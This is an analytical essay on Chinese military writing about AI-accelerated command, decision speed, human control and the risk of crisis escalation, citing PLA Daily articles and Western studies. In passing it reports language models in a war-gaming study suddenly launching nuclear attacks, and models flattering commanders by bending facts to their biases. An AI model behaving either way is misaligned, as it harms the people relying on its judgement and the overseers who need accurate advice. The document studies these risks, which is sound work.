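# Chinese military strategists on intelligentized warfare, decision speed and crisis escalation

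## What intelligentized warfare means and who writes about it

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for the kind of war it expects to fight next, in which artificial intelligence will matter as much as networks and precision weapons do now. The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese officers and military academics have written about intelligentized warfare since about 2016. They expect software to sort sensor reports, suggest plans and pass on orders faster than a human staff can, and they expect the side that decides sooner and better to win. Speed is also dangerous in a crisis, because leaders with no time to check a report or wait for the other side's reply may start or widen a war they did not want. Do the Chinese officers who want AI to speed up command also think that this speed could make them lose control of a crisis?

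Well before PLA strategists took up AI, they held firm ideas about controlling wars and equally firm ideas about striking early in them, and the two sets of ideas were always in tension.

### The stages of war

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages according to the technology that does most to decide it. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, sets out the usual sequence. In mechanized warfare, which ran through much of the twentieth century, machines replaced human strength, and winning depended on how far tanks and ships could move and how much their ammunition could destroy. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) began to take over in the 1990s. Networks joined tanks, ships and aircraft into one system, and winning depended on gathering information and keeping it from the enemy. In intelligentized warfare, AI takes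 over some of the thinking, including headquarters jobs that officers previously did with the help of computers. Few PLA writers define the term outright, but three did in a defence newspaper in 2019, writing of using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence".

The stages overlap. In November 2020 China's Ministry of National Defense announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made significant progress on informatization, so the theorists were describing a third stage while the troops were still working through the second. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains part of the appeal. Informatization had given the PLA more data than its people could use, and AI promised to process it at machine speed. (Her title refers to a prediction by some PLA thinkers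 that combat will one day move too fast for human thought.)

Official endorsement came in 2017. The government's national AI plan, published that July, listed support for command decisions among the military uses of AI. On October 18 Xi Jinping called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" in his report to the Party's 19th congress. A Party congress meets only once every five years, so a phrase in the leader's report carries weight. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". By late 2020 the defence ministry was describing intelligent military systems as a major trend in military affairs worldwide. These statements settled the direction, but Xi's phrase did not specify how much a machine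 should decide, or how fast.

### The terms of the argument

PLA writers borrow much of their language about speed from the United States. The OODA loop, devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, breaks a fight into a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For example, a destroyer's crew picks up an aircraft on radar, works out that it is a bomber on an attack course, chooses to fire and launches a missile. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. Informatized war sped up the passing of information, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that PLA writers expect AI to speed up every step of the loop. These writers hope to gain decision superiority, the ability to make better decisions sooner than the enemy can. A staff has it when it recognizes a landing as a feint and moves its reserves to the real beach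 before the enemy notices that the trick has failed.

People can have three roles in this cycle, each saving time over the one before but removing a chance to stop. A human in the loop approves each action, as when a drone pilot must authorize every strike. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, like an officer who watches an automatic gun fire at incoming missiles and can switch it off. A human out of the loop takes no part once the system is running. For example, a crew might launch a drone that finds and attacks radars on its own and can't be recalled.

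Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows wider or more violent although neither side intended it. For example, one side might jam a satellite to blind the enemy's conventional missiles without knowing that the enemy also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. *Managing Conflict*, another CNA study (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016), defines inadvertent escalation more narrowly, as a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know about or did not take seriously enough. It uses a separate term, accidental escalation, for cases caused by broken equipment, misunderstood orders or misidentified targets. Fast automated command could produce both. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first. Missile submarines hidden at sea contribute to it because an attacker who cannot find them gains little from a surprise attack.

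### Who writes, and with what authority

The Academy of Military Science is the institution closest to doctrine. It works directly for the CMC, formulates strategy and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. Its best-known book is *The Science of Military Strategy*, whose 2013 edition is a main source for how PLA thinkers saw crisis and war before AI became central to the subject. The National Defense University educates officers and publishes its own book, also titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, with editions in 2015 and 2017.

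Most of the public discussion of intelligentized warfare appears on the military theory pages of *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper. The articles are signed, often by Academy researchers, and are shorter and looser than journal papers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that such outlets are not research publications and that their contributors often pass quickly over technical problems. Defence engineers also write about the subject, and Kania thought technical officers and command officers probably saw AI differently. So do civilian academics, some of whom regularly meet American counterparts to discuss crisis management. Laird (2017) leaves these academics out of *War Control*, a CNAS study, on the ground that their views typically have little bearing on Chinese military officials. That may be too dismissive, but a warning from a civilian professor is weaker evidence about the PLA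 than the same warning from an Academy colonel.

When a colonel publishes an article in *PLA Daily* calling for faster decisions, someone has authorized it. The paper belongs to the Party's army, and its editors would not print an argument that the Party had ruled out. Kaufman and Hartnett judge a text by its author's post, its publisher and whether a higher body reviewed it, and they assume that a reviewed work at least agrees with the reviewing institution's views. Unlike doctrine, which binds commanders, a signed article binds nobody. The PLA's nearest equivalent to Western doctrine is its operational regulations, and two theory articles can contradict each other without either one breaching them. A reader can safely infer from one article only that its line of thinking has some following in the PLA. Textbooks deserve more weight because officers learn from them, though Laird points out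 that even these reveal far less about what the PLA would do than its classified war plans presumably would.

This distinction matters more because the PLA had not settled its position. In 2017 Kania found no coherent, agreed set of ideas about AI in war, and expected further debate. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reviewed 52 articles published up to December 2020 and found no consensus even on a definition of intelligentized warfare. They concluded that the PLA did not yet have an official understanding of it, and that doctrine would probably have to wait until it did. These findings describe 2017 and 2020, and AI has changed a great deal since. But they imply that an officer who called for speed in an article from that period was arguing about a question the PLA had not yet settled.

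### War control before AI

The PLA had a much older body of thought on crises. War control (战争控制) is its doctrine that leaders can deliberately limit, steer and end crises and wars. The official military encyclopedia of 2007 extends it to a war's outbreak, development, scale, intensity and consequences. Western readers tend to translate the term as escalation control, which is close, but Kaufman and Hartnett warn against equating it with de-escalation. They read its aim as keeping events from becoming too fast or too intense for one's own side to shape the outcome.

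PLA writing on war control already expresses a worry that events may move faster than the people in charge can respond. The usual remedy was to decide faster. Several PLA authors, among them Lieutenant General Liu Shenyang, then deputy commander of the Jinan Military Region, argued that because a crisis compresses time, commanders must shorten their decision processes and respond more quickly. Lin Yi of the General Staff Department added that the "democratic" decision-making of peacetime must give way to an "authoritative" kind. An officer with this training would find it natural to see AI as a tool of crisis control.

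War control begins with limited aims. The Academy's strategists wrote in the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* that a local war has limited political, military and economic goals, and that its main purpose is to make the opponent compromise, not to threaten his existence. PLA authors also want commanders to limit the war's targets, weapons, area and length. They rank political goals above military ones, and the same book warns that a state that insists on achieving every military objective may get stuck in a war it can no longer control. Laird finds that Chinese strategists favored restraint mainly because they feared an uncontrolled local war would derail the economy, and with it the Party's hold on power. Fear of nuclear war played a small part.

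Alongside these limits, the Academy's strategists advised seizing the initiative early. Once preparations are complete, they wrote, a force should attack quickly and violently, catch the enemy unawares and break up his system of operations in a short opening period. If victory is not certain, it should delay. Three officers at the Shijiazhuang Army Command Academy, Zhang Yu, Liu Sihai and Xia Chengxiao, went further in *China Military Science* in 2010. They argued that the PLA's long-professed principle of striking only after the enemy has struck is a poor way to gain the initiative on an informatized battlefield. They named two moments for attacking first: while the enemy is still assembling his forces, and when the signs of an invasion are clear. They still claimed to respect the old principle at the level of strategy, which suggests that it can be interpreted broadly.

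The third element is managing how the opponent reacts. PLA authors recommend keeping communication channels open and sending clear signals, and some warn that embargoes or blockades can corner an opponent. They also recommend force. The Chinese word translated as deterrence, *weishe* (威慑), covers both discouraging an opponent from acting and compelling him to give way. Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang of the National Defense University wrote that a small battle may stop a large war. Chen Xiancai, whose 2018 article appears in CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, argued that escalating a crisis is often the only effective way to resolve a conflict.

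A commander probably couldn't follow all of this advice at once. Suppose the PLA fires a few missiles during a standoff to test the other side's resolve, as some of these authors would allow. The other side knows that the PLA believes in opening a war suddenly and violently, and it has minutes to judge whether the missiles are a test or the start of a war. If it decides they are the start of a war, it has strong reason to hit back hard before it loses the means to do so. Kaufman and Hartnett consider such a misreading a serious risk, especially in what PLA writers call quasi-war, when forces are already operating and have orders both to prevent a war and to prepare to win one. Even preparations could be misread, since a force getting ready to strike first looks much the same whether or not it intends to strike.

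Laird contrasts the PLA's emphasis on initiative with the lesson that American and Soviet leaders took from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Alexander George, an American scholar of international relations, argued that managing a crisis requires both sides to slow their forces down and create pauses, giving diplomats time to exchange proposals and governments time to think. An army intent on seizing the initiative tries to avoid such pauses. Laird concedes that the PLA is not alone in seeking the initiative, since American joint doctrine makes seizing it a phase of its campaign plans. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* likewise counts military doctrines that favour initiative among the factors that could turn a crisis between the two countries into a war.

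The two American studies partly disagree on whether PLA authors noticed the problem. Kaufman and Hartnett saw a growing awareness, in some parts of the PLA, that wars can begin by accident or misunderstanding. They cite two National Defense University authors who, in 2007, wanted troops kept apart in a crisis to prevent accidental clashes. Laird found no direct discussion of accidental or inadvertent escalation, but he does not read Chinese and covered a narrower set of texts, so Kaufman and Hartnett's finding is probably more reliable. More importantly, neither study found an author who asked whether the PLA's own rule of early attack might cause the escalation that war control is meant to prevent, though some authors admitted that a show of force can backfire. Some may have asked in private. Laird allows that strategists may avoid the subject in print so as not to reveal weaknesses to an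 adversary.

Confidence may be the simpler explanation. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Planning for Escalation* describes two decades of Chinese writing in which both civilian and military authors trust that a state with the right tools can control escalation, and worry more about uncertainty than about risk. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a 2019 study of Chinese views on nuclear escalation, argues that China believes a war with the United States would stay conventional, and that this belief may make it harder for China to see how such a war could turn nuclear.

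Technology added to this confidence. The three Shijiazhuang officers argued that better reconnaissance makes a war easier to understand, that modern command systems shorten the time needed to bring it under control, and that precision weapons limit its scale. Liu Shenyang also treated speed as part of control, and wanted the idea of war control to guide the development of weapons that "can see more clearly, respond more quickly, and strike more accurately".

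## The case for deciding faster, with the commander keeping the final say

In the spring of 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Kania found that the match prompted high-level seminars in the PLA, which usually drew lessons from other countries' wars. One commentary she quotes compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Influential strategists concluded that a machine could do the kind of analysis war demands, and might reveal things a human commander would miss.

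The comparison with Go makes machines look more capable than they would be in a crisis. Both Go players see the whole board and follow the same rules, and a program can learn by playing against itself millions of times. A commander in the Taiwan Strait would see only part of the situation at best, and there aren't millions of past crises for a program to learn from. Kania herself doubted that the PLA could easily collect the data military algorithms would need about its own forces and its adversaries'.

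The CMC's Joint Staff Department, which runs operational planning at the top of the command system, called on the PLA to use AI's "tremendous potential" in command and decision support. PLA writers also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA wanted software that would propose courses of action and estimate how each would turn out, so that an American commander could keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle".

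Some PLA thinkers went further. They reasoned that once combat reached the "battlefield singularity" of Kania's title, where it moves too fast for people to keep up, commanders would have to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". They would supervise the system and step in when needed instead of approving each action. Kania found this distinction in PLA writing and in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. An operator can approve every shot when flying one aircraft but will mostly have to trust the software when watching a dozen. PLA writers also discussed taking people out of the loop altogether, though Kania thought full autonomy was unlikely soon.

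Her reason for that doubt can also support the opposite conclusion. PLA leaders are reluctant to delegate authority, and information technology made the habit worse by enabling "skip-echelon command", in which a senior officer bypasses the levels below him to direct a small unit himself. A leader who distrusts his subordinates might welcome a machine that lets him work around them. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander in the Northern Theater, hoped that big data would make command more "scientific" and clear away the fog of war. But a leader who will not delegate to a colonel may not delegate to software either, especially over missiles, which the CMC controls directly. The Party also worries about machines that do not behave as intended. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party.

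Both tendencies could operate at once, at different levels. Senior leaders may accept a machine that advises them and checks everyone below them, but refuse to let it act without them. The PLA has not given up central control in the years since. *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* ("Drawing Combat Power from 'Flexible Command'"), a contributor's article in PLA Daily in October 2026, called for more agile procedures and for authority that shifts with the situation, provided that command stays centralized and unified.

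Officers who worked on crises also favoured faster decisions. *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) describes the ideas of Li Minghai, a senior colonel and deputy director of the National Defense University's centre for war and crisis response. Li wanted the PLA to combine AI with what he called the algorithm game, so that it could control a war effectively once it broke out. Liu Shenyang had earlier argued that commanders should decide faster in a crisis, and Li made the same argument but wanted software to speed up the decisions.

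### From three days to ten minutes

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu wrote in PLA Daily on 18 May 2021 that one cycle of the OODA loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. If these figures are right, the loop became more than 400 times faster between 1991 and 2003. By the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones were finding and striking targets almost simultaneously.

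The figures are unsourced and almost certainly do not measure the same thing. The last one is for a drone that carries both a camera and a weapon. It covers the sequence that another contributor to PLA Daily (2021) had set out that March for precision strikes: find and identify the target, track it, hit it and assess the damage. Three days is far too long for that sequence and looks more like the time a large coalition needs to plan, approve and fly a day's air attacks. A general choosing where to land a division and a drone crew attacking a truck both go through a decision loop, but a faster crew is weak evidence of how fast the general can decide.

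Nearly all of the fall in strike times also came before modern AI. The American forces that supposedly needed ten minutes in 2003 were fighting an informatized war, with satellite links, precision weapons and human operators. The series is therefore decent evidence that networks make strikes faster, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI will speed up command. None of the figures covers the most important decision in a crisis, whether to open fire at all.

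Li, Zhang and Cao concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look "dull and slow", and that moments of advantage are getting harder to catch. Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao, writing on the same newspaper page, gave a more practical reason for haste. On a battlefield where the enemy destroys whatever it finds, they wrote, a force that has just attacked must scatter before the enemy can complete one OODA loop. This argument doesn't depend on war getting faster, because a missile unit that waits an hour for permission to move may be destroyed in that time. Lu and Liu also recommended pre-emptive long-range strikes on the bases, ports and airfields from which an enemy would attack, which they classed as a form of protection.

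### How AI would shorten each step

The fullest recent account is *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI Is Reshaping the Command Support System of Modern War"), which Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University published on China Military Online in October 2026. All their examples come from foreign armies, so the article is better evidence of what PLA educators admire than of what the PLA can do.

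The observing step is slow because reports sit in separate systems until analysts sort them by hand. AI can merge the reports, screen out false ones and rank the threats. Li and Ji point to Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and open-source reports into one picture. They repeat press reports that a team of ten Ukrainians using Delta beat two NATO battalions in a 2025 exercise.

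Orienting means working out what the picture shows. The PLA Daily author of March 2021 expected algorithms to recognize particular targets and predict their movements, with human experience helping to pick out the important ones. A crisis is most likely to go wrong at this step, because a column of ships leaving port may be starting an exercise or an invasion, and better sensors may not show which.

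Li and Ji describe Marichka, a Ukrainian program that helps commanders decide by comparing the two sides' forces, estimating possible losses and drawing several plans on an interactive map. It shortens planning for brigades and regiments, but the commander still chooses the objective, the timing and the forces.

Acting is faster when orders do not have to pass down through each level. Commanders can build rules into the weapons beforehand. Li and Ji write that Russian crews need only mark out an area and set limits for their drones, which then search for targets and attack by themselves. Finally, AI can assess the damage while a strike is still going on, so the next cycle begins at once. Li and Ji caution that when algorithms deliver the assessment, their speed also multiplies the harm from a mistake. They want human review and a traceable line of responsibility to develop alongside the technology.

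These steps save time in two ways. Faster sorting leaves the commander's decision to him and could even give him longer to think. If a staff needs ten minutes instead of an hour to assemble a picture of the situation, he can spend the other fifty questioning it. The drones save time because nobody reviews the target after launch, which leaves a person to decide only where to draw a boundary on a map. An army could speed up sorting without giving up that review. But an army that teaches its officers to seize the initiative will be tempted to use the fifty minutes to attack sooner.

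### The case in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, printed in PLA Daily, the two reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They write that AGI would react faster and know more than any human, and would give autonomous weapons the speed and numbers to overwhelm a defence.

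Two of the PLA authors who make the largest claims for machine speed also explain why it might be dangerous. They take up the historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, and they agree that AGI could prevent many such mistakes. But they also think that precise predictions could make leaders overconfident enough to gamble, and that if attack becomes much easier than defence, the best way to defend is to strike first, which raises the risk of war.

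In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu describes a 2026 PLA Daily commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentator believed the campaign was the first to use AI throughout the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. The commentator called it a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, starting with systems that track the enemy in real time and predict its intentions. A real campaign is better evidence than a board game, but this one shows AI helping the stronger side in a war already under way, and provides little evidence about a standoff between two nuclear powers.

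Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, went further in *China Military Science* in 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (a Ukrainian news report on Chinese officers and AI), Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu also wanted the PLA to use AI to stay ahead of an opponent in understanding the situation, command decisions and psychological warfare. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more limited role for algorithms, which would help commanders process information and draw up plans but not automate their decisions.

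The PLA's procurement has followed this argument. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, looking for AI in command, surveillance and targeting, though such requests show only what the PLA wants. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect and adds that outsiders cannot reliably measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The bureau's researchers expect better simulations to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for an eventual "command brain".

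One experiment seems to quantify the gain. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a paper by Bo Huang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, published in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on March 12, 2026. The team built an assistant for battalion headquarters that uses large language models to pick out urgent reports and identify missing information. They tested it against five military experts, with an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. The main result was a 43% gain in speed.

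Reports disagree about which two things the 43% speed figure compares. CW Pakistan's text says the command team acted faster "than before", which suggests a comparison of the same people with and without the software, but its headline says the machine outperformed human commanders. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, relying on the South China Morning Post, also says the AI beat experienced commanders. The percentage is ambiguous too, since a ten-minute decision would take about seven minutes if the team worked at 1.43 times its old rate, but under six if it cut the time by 43%. The accompanying figure of over 90% accuracy is for finding or recalling information, and neither report gives a score for the quality of the decisions.

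The coverage also calls for some care. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* accused the South China Morning Post of completely misrepresenting an earlier paper from the same journal, in a story that preceded an 11.5% fall in Baidu's share price. The 2026 experiment probably shows that a language model can help a small staff find things faster in a simulation, but it does not show that an AI commander beats a human one.

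### What the commander keeps

PLA writers' standard answer to the worry that all this leaves no place for people is that machines sort the data and draft the options, while a human commander makes the decision and bears responsibility for it. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that PLA Daily has repeated this assurance year after year, and more often as its coverage of AI has grown. In December 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How Command Skills Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms") likewise wrote that algorithms are good at fast calculation and at finding patterns in masses of information, while people understand complicated situations, make value judgements and carry the ultimate responsibility.

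Researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang have followed a version of this rule. The South China Morning Post reports that they gave a "virtual commander" supreme authority over all branches of the PLA in computer war games, but confined it to the laboratory.

The argument centres on responsibility. An algorithm cannot answer to the Party for a lost battle or an unwanted war, so a person must. This is a sound reason for holding a person accountable, but it does not guarantee that the person can judge the machine's plans. Suppose an officer has thirty seconds to choose among three plans, all generated by the same software that assembled the picture of the battlefield. The officer will be fully responsible for the choice but may have contributed very little to it.

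Rong and Hu wrote that the safeguard also has a military drawback, because intelligent weapons lose much of their power to deter if humans keep the authority to fire them. But handing over that authority, they wrote, would let machines decide who lives and dies. They cited a war-gaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and concluded that AI must stay under human control. They did not say how a commander could keep that control without giving up speed. Neither did *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, an article by three PLA authors that China Military Online published in November 2026. The three expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it, while remaining the final arbiters.

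PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("Uncertainty in Intelligentized Operational Command") warns that AI has not removed uncertainty from command but has hidden it in every link of the chain. A commander who receives a clean map with every enemy unit marked cannot easily tell which marks are guesses. The software may also favour what he already believes. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily called it a "severe threat" when models alter facts to suit a user's biases. If a general suspects that an exercise is cover for an attack, and the software finds evidence to support him, his approval adds no independent check.

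Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao come closest to asking for a commander who can slow things down. In *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径* (2026) ("A Dialectical View of Precise Command"), which PLA Daily printed in June, they write that speed must serve the overall aim of the operation and that the commander should set its rhythm, quick or slow as the situation requires. But they also tell commanders not to wait for complete information and to decide boldly to catch fleeting opportunities, so an officer could cite the article to justify either pausing or attacking at once.

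Either choice takes judgement, which officers develop through experience, and the PLA has been losing experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Seven months later the Joint Staff Department, which had called for AI in command, still had no chief.

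## The warnings that faster decisions could cause escalation

A commander who has never fought may struggle to tell a false alarm from an attack, especially without time to check. PLA authors wrote about this lack of time well before the investigations of 2026. The clearest short account is 管控好智能化风险 ("Managing the Risks of Intelligentization"), which Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei published in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020. The newspaper did not give their ranks or posts, so it is unclear whether they were strategists, engineers or political officers. Like any signed contribution, their article has only limited authority.

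### From less time to a first strike

Xu and Yang imagine a fully automated battlefield. As soon as war breaks out, an AI system picks targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designs fast, precise strikes on them. Because one side needs less time to decide, its opponent has less time to respond. Neither side wants to be caught on the defensive, so the temptation to strike first rises sharply and strategic stability is at great risk. Xu and Yang add that a misjudgment could be devastating if machines also make the strategic decisions.

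They cover all this in one short paragraph and leave unclear what striking first would mean, since their imagined war has already begun when the system starts choosing targets. A government that expects such an attack might start the war itself, before the enemy can use its software. Or it might escalate a war already under way, for instance by hitting the other side's silos before it can launch the missiles in them. The second possibility is more alarming, since silos usually hold nuclear missiles.

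An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a country's radar reports an attack on its missile brigades, and officers need 15 minutes to check the report against a second sensor and telephone the other side. In the past, the enemy's preparations would have given an hour's warning, leaving 45 minutes after the check to consult, move the launchers or order a counterattack. Now the enemy's software plans and orders strikes so quickly that the warning comes only five minutes before impact, and the missiles would land ten minutes before the check was finished. The country's leaders can either fire on an unchecked report or wait to see whether missiles arrive.

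Whether it is better to fire or wait depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that firing on a false report, and so starting a war nobody wanted, does 90 units of harm, while waiting on a true one does 10 because some forces are lost before they can be used. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, the expected harm is 10*p* from waiting and 90(1 − *p*) from firing, so firing is better only when *p* is above 90%. But if the brigades are the country's only means of hitting back, waiting on a true report could also do 90 units of harm. The threshold then drops to 50%, and leaders who think a real attack is slightly more likely than a false alarm have a reason to fire. Their opponent can make the same calculation and, knowing that they might fire at roughly even odds, has more reason to fire first.

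The result therefore depends heavily on how vulnerable the forces are. If the country also had missile submarines at sea, able to retaliate whatever happened on land, the loss from waiting might be only 1 unit, and its leaders should hold fire unless they were about 99% sure. The result also depends on the check staying slow. If software could compare the sensors and contact the other side in three minutes, the check would fit into the five minutes available. This is probably the best argument that fast command could help prevent a war, provided the check is independent of the system that raised the alarm.

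### Two scholars who expect nuclear stability to hold

The most careful Chinese reply to this kind of warning centers on secure retaliation. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), argue that AI speeds up fighting but barely affects nuclear deterrence. Both were civilian academics, Jia at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University. They do not mention Xu and Yang, but the writers they dispute include Luo Xi, who had warned in the magazine *World Affairs* in 2019 that AI decision aids could shorten a war and so make escalation more likely.

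Jia and Wang accept that AI will speed up decisions, and expect it to improve every step of the OODA loop. They describe the human pilot's decision as the weak link in an advanced fighter, and write that a side with a much faster loop can make the enemy's whole system collapse. But they call this "informatized plus specialized intelligence" rather than a new stage of war, and consider talk of a fundamental change to intelligentized war inaccurate. In their view, AI matters in battles and campaigns, and affects strategy only through the forces it strengthens.

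Their argument about nuclear weapons rests mostly on physical limits. An algorithm can only process what a sensor detects, so better software will not find a missile that gives no usable radar or infrared signal. Drones with conventional warheads cannot break a hardened silo, and they would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. A limited number of underwater drones could not locate and sink every missile submarine. AI would also improve missile defence only a little, because it may help an interceptor recognize its target but does not make the interceptor faster or much cheaper. Both sides could therefore still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither would have a reason to launch one.

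Jia and Wang write in a footnote that a country with reliable retaliation has no need for launch on warning, the practice of firing when sensors report incoming missiles and before any have landed. Such a country can avoid shortening its decision time further. In the invented example, it can finish its 15-minute check even if the missiles land first.

This is a strong answer to the fear that AI will make a nuclear first strike attractive, though it has limits. Jia and Wang apply it to both large and small arsenals, but a smaller force has less margin if an enemy finds a few of its hiding places. They cite an estimate that China had only 290 warheads in 2019. Leaders' beliefs also matter, because a leader who wrongly thinks enemy software has found his submarines will still feel the pressure of the five minutes.

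Jia and Wang are less convincing about conventional war, where they claim that AI makes peace more secure. They argue that China and the United States can each destroy the bases, airfields, radars and carriers that the other's forces depend on, and that AI-guided drones will make those attacks more effective without making the targets any less exposed. They conclude that neither side should want to start a war, since it would cripple both.

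Xu and Yang's reasoning implies that exposed airfields are a reason to attack first, while a side still has the forces to do so, whereas Jia and Wang treat them as a reason not to attack at all. Jia and Wang are right only if the side hit first can still strike back, and their own account gives reason to doubt this. They say that a conventional force stops working once it has lost enough of its key points, and that drone swarms able to survive and strike back are a long-term possibility. They also concede that conventional deterrence is less stable than nuclear deterrence. They think a war between China and the United States would most probably be fought in the western Pacific, so a crisis there would involve, from the start, the forces with the most to lose by waiting.

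### Reconnaissance that looks like an attack

Jia and Wang accept that a conventional clash could also endanger nuclear forces by accident. They quote an example from the arms control scholars Zhao Tong and Li Bin. In it, the United States sends underwater drones to threaten China's attack submarines, but the same drones could threaten the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. China cannot tell which submarines the Americans are targeting and responds forcefully. The Americans take the response as a provocation, and the two sides escalate in turn.

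Xu and Yang had made the same point more broadly. They wrote that algorithms control underwater drones, aircraft, craft in near space and software in computer networks, and that it is getting harder to tell whether such systems are scouting or attacking. An opponent may mistake scouting for a direct attack, even if neither government believes that striking first would give it an advantage. Faster decisions increase this risk because they leave less time to call and ask what a drone is doing, but the same mistake could happen under a slow command system.

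Xu and Yang also feared that unmanned forces would make governments more willing to fight, because swarms are relatively cheap and an army that sends machines loses fewer soldiers. The argument is plausible, but a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge and may find it easier to let the matter drop. Xu and Yang do not consider that cheap drones could therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to grow into a war.

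Xu and Yang use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why countries would field such systems before they are reliable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Two rivals would be safer if both waited until their AI worked properly. But if only one waits, it may lose a strategic advantage, and no great power dares take that risk. So both field systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

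Once several armies have done so, Xu and Yang expect the systems to interfere with one another and cause more accidents. Enemies will also try to break into them and feed them false data. In the invented example, the five-minute warning would come from this kind of system. Despite their paper's title, they propose no way of managing these risks and say only that readers should take them very seriously.

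### Software that agrees with its commander

Software can also misrepresent a crisis by giving a commander the answers he wants to hear. Liu describes a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 on this sycophancy, which dealt mainly with generative AI in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. The article warned that a sycophantic model may ignore alternatives to a choice the commander has already made, making tactical and strategic miscalculation more likely.

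The day before, China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻 (CCTV News), had explained to a general audience why AI models tend to agree with users, in *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026) ("How to Stop AI Models from Just Agreeing with You"). Developers train most models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that make them feel good. Tian Tian, an AI safety specialist, said that current models rarely get a clear factual question wrong, such as whether the sun or the moon is closer to the earth, but are more likely to follow the user's preference when a question is ambiguous.

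It may be unclear whether ships leaving port are about to invade, and a general who asks an AI model may reveal the answer he expects through his wording. Tian advises users to ask without suggesting an answer. A staff could make this a drill by asking what the ships might be doing and requiring at least one peaceful explanation. But Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences doubted that developers who rely on human feedback could fully remove models' tendency to give the answer a user seems to expect. Because the drill takes time, a hurried staff would also be quick to drop it.

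Sycophancy adds to the hidden uncertainty that PLA Daily warned of in November 2026. In June of that year, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao had written in the same newspaper that floods of data and fast-changing situations could create new kinds of fog, and that commanders who pursued precision mechanically risked misjudgment. Both warnings are hard to reconcile with the older belief in war control, whose proponents expected better reconnaissance to make wars easier to manage.

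Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang made a related argument about simulations in 2020, on the same page of PLA Daily as Xu and Yang's article. They wrote that complex military events are partly random, so even the average of many computer runs may be far from what happens, and a better model cannot remove the error. They wanted officers to use simulations to understand a problem, not to predict its outcome, but a commander with only five minutes to decide will mostly want a prediction.

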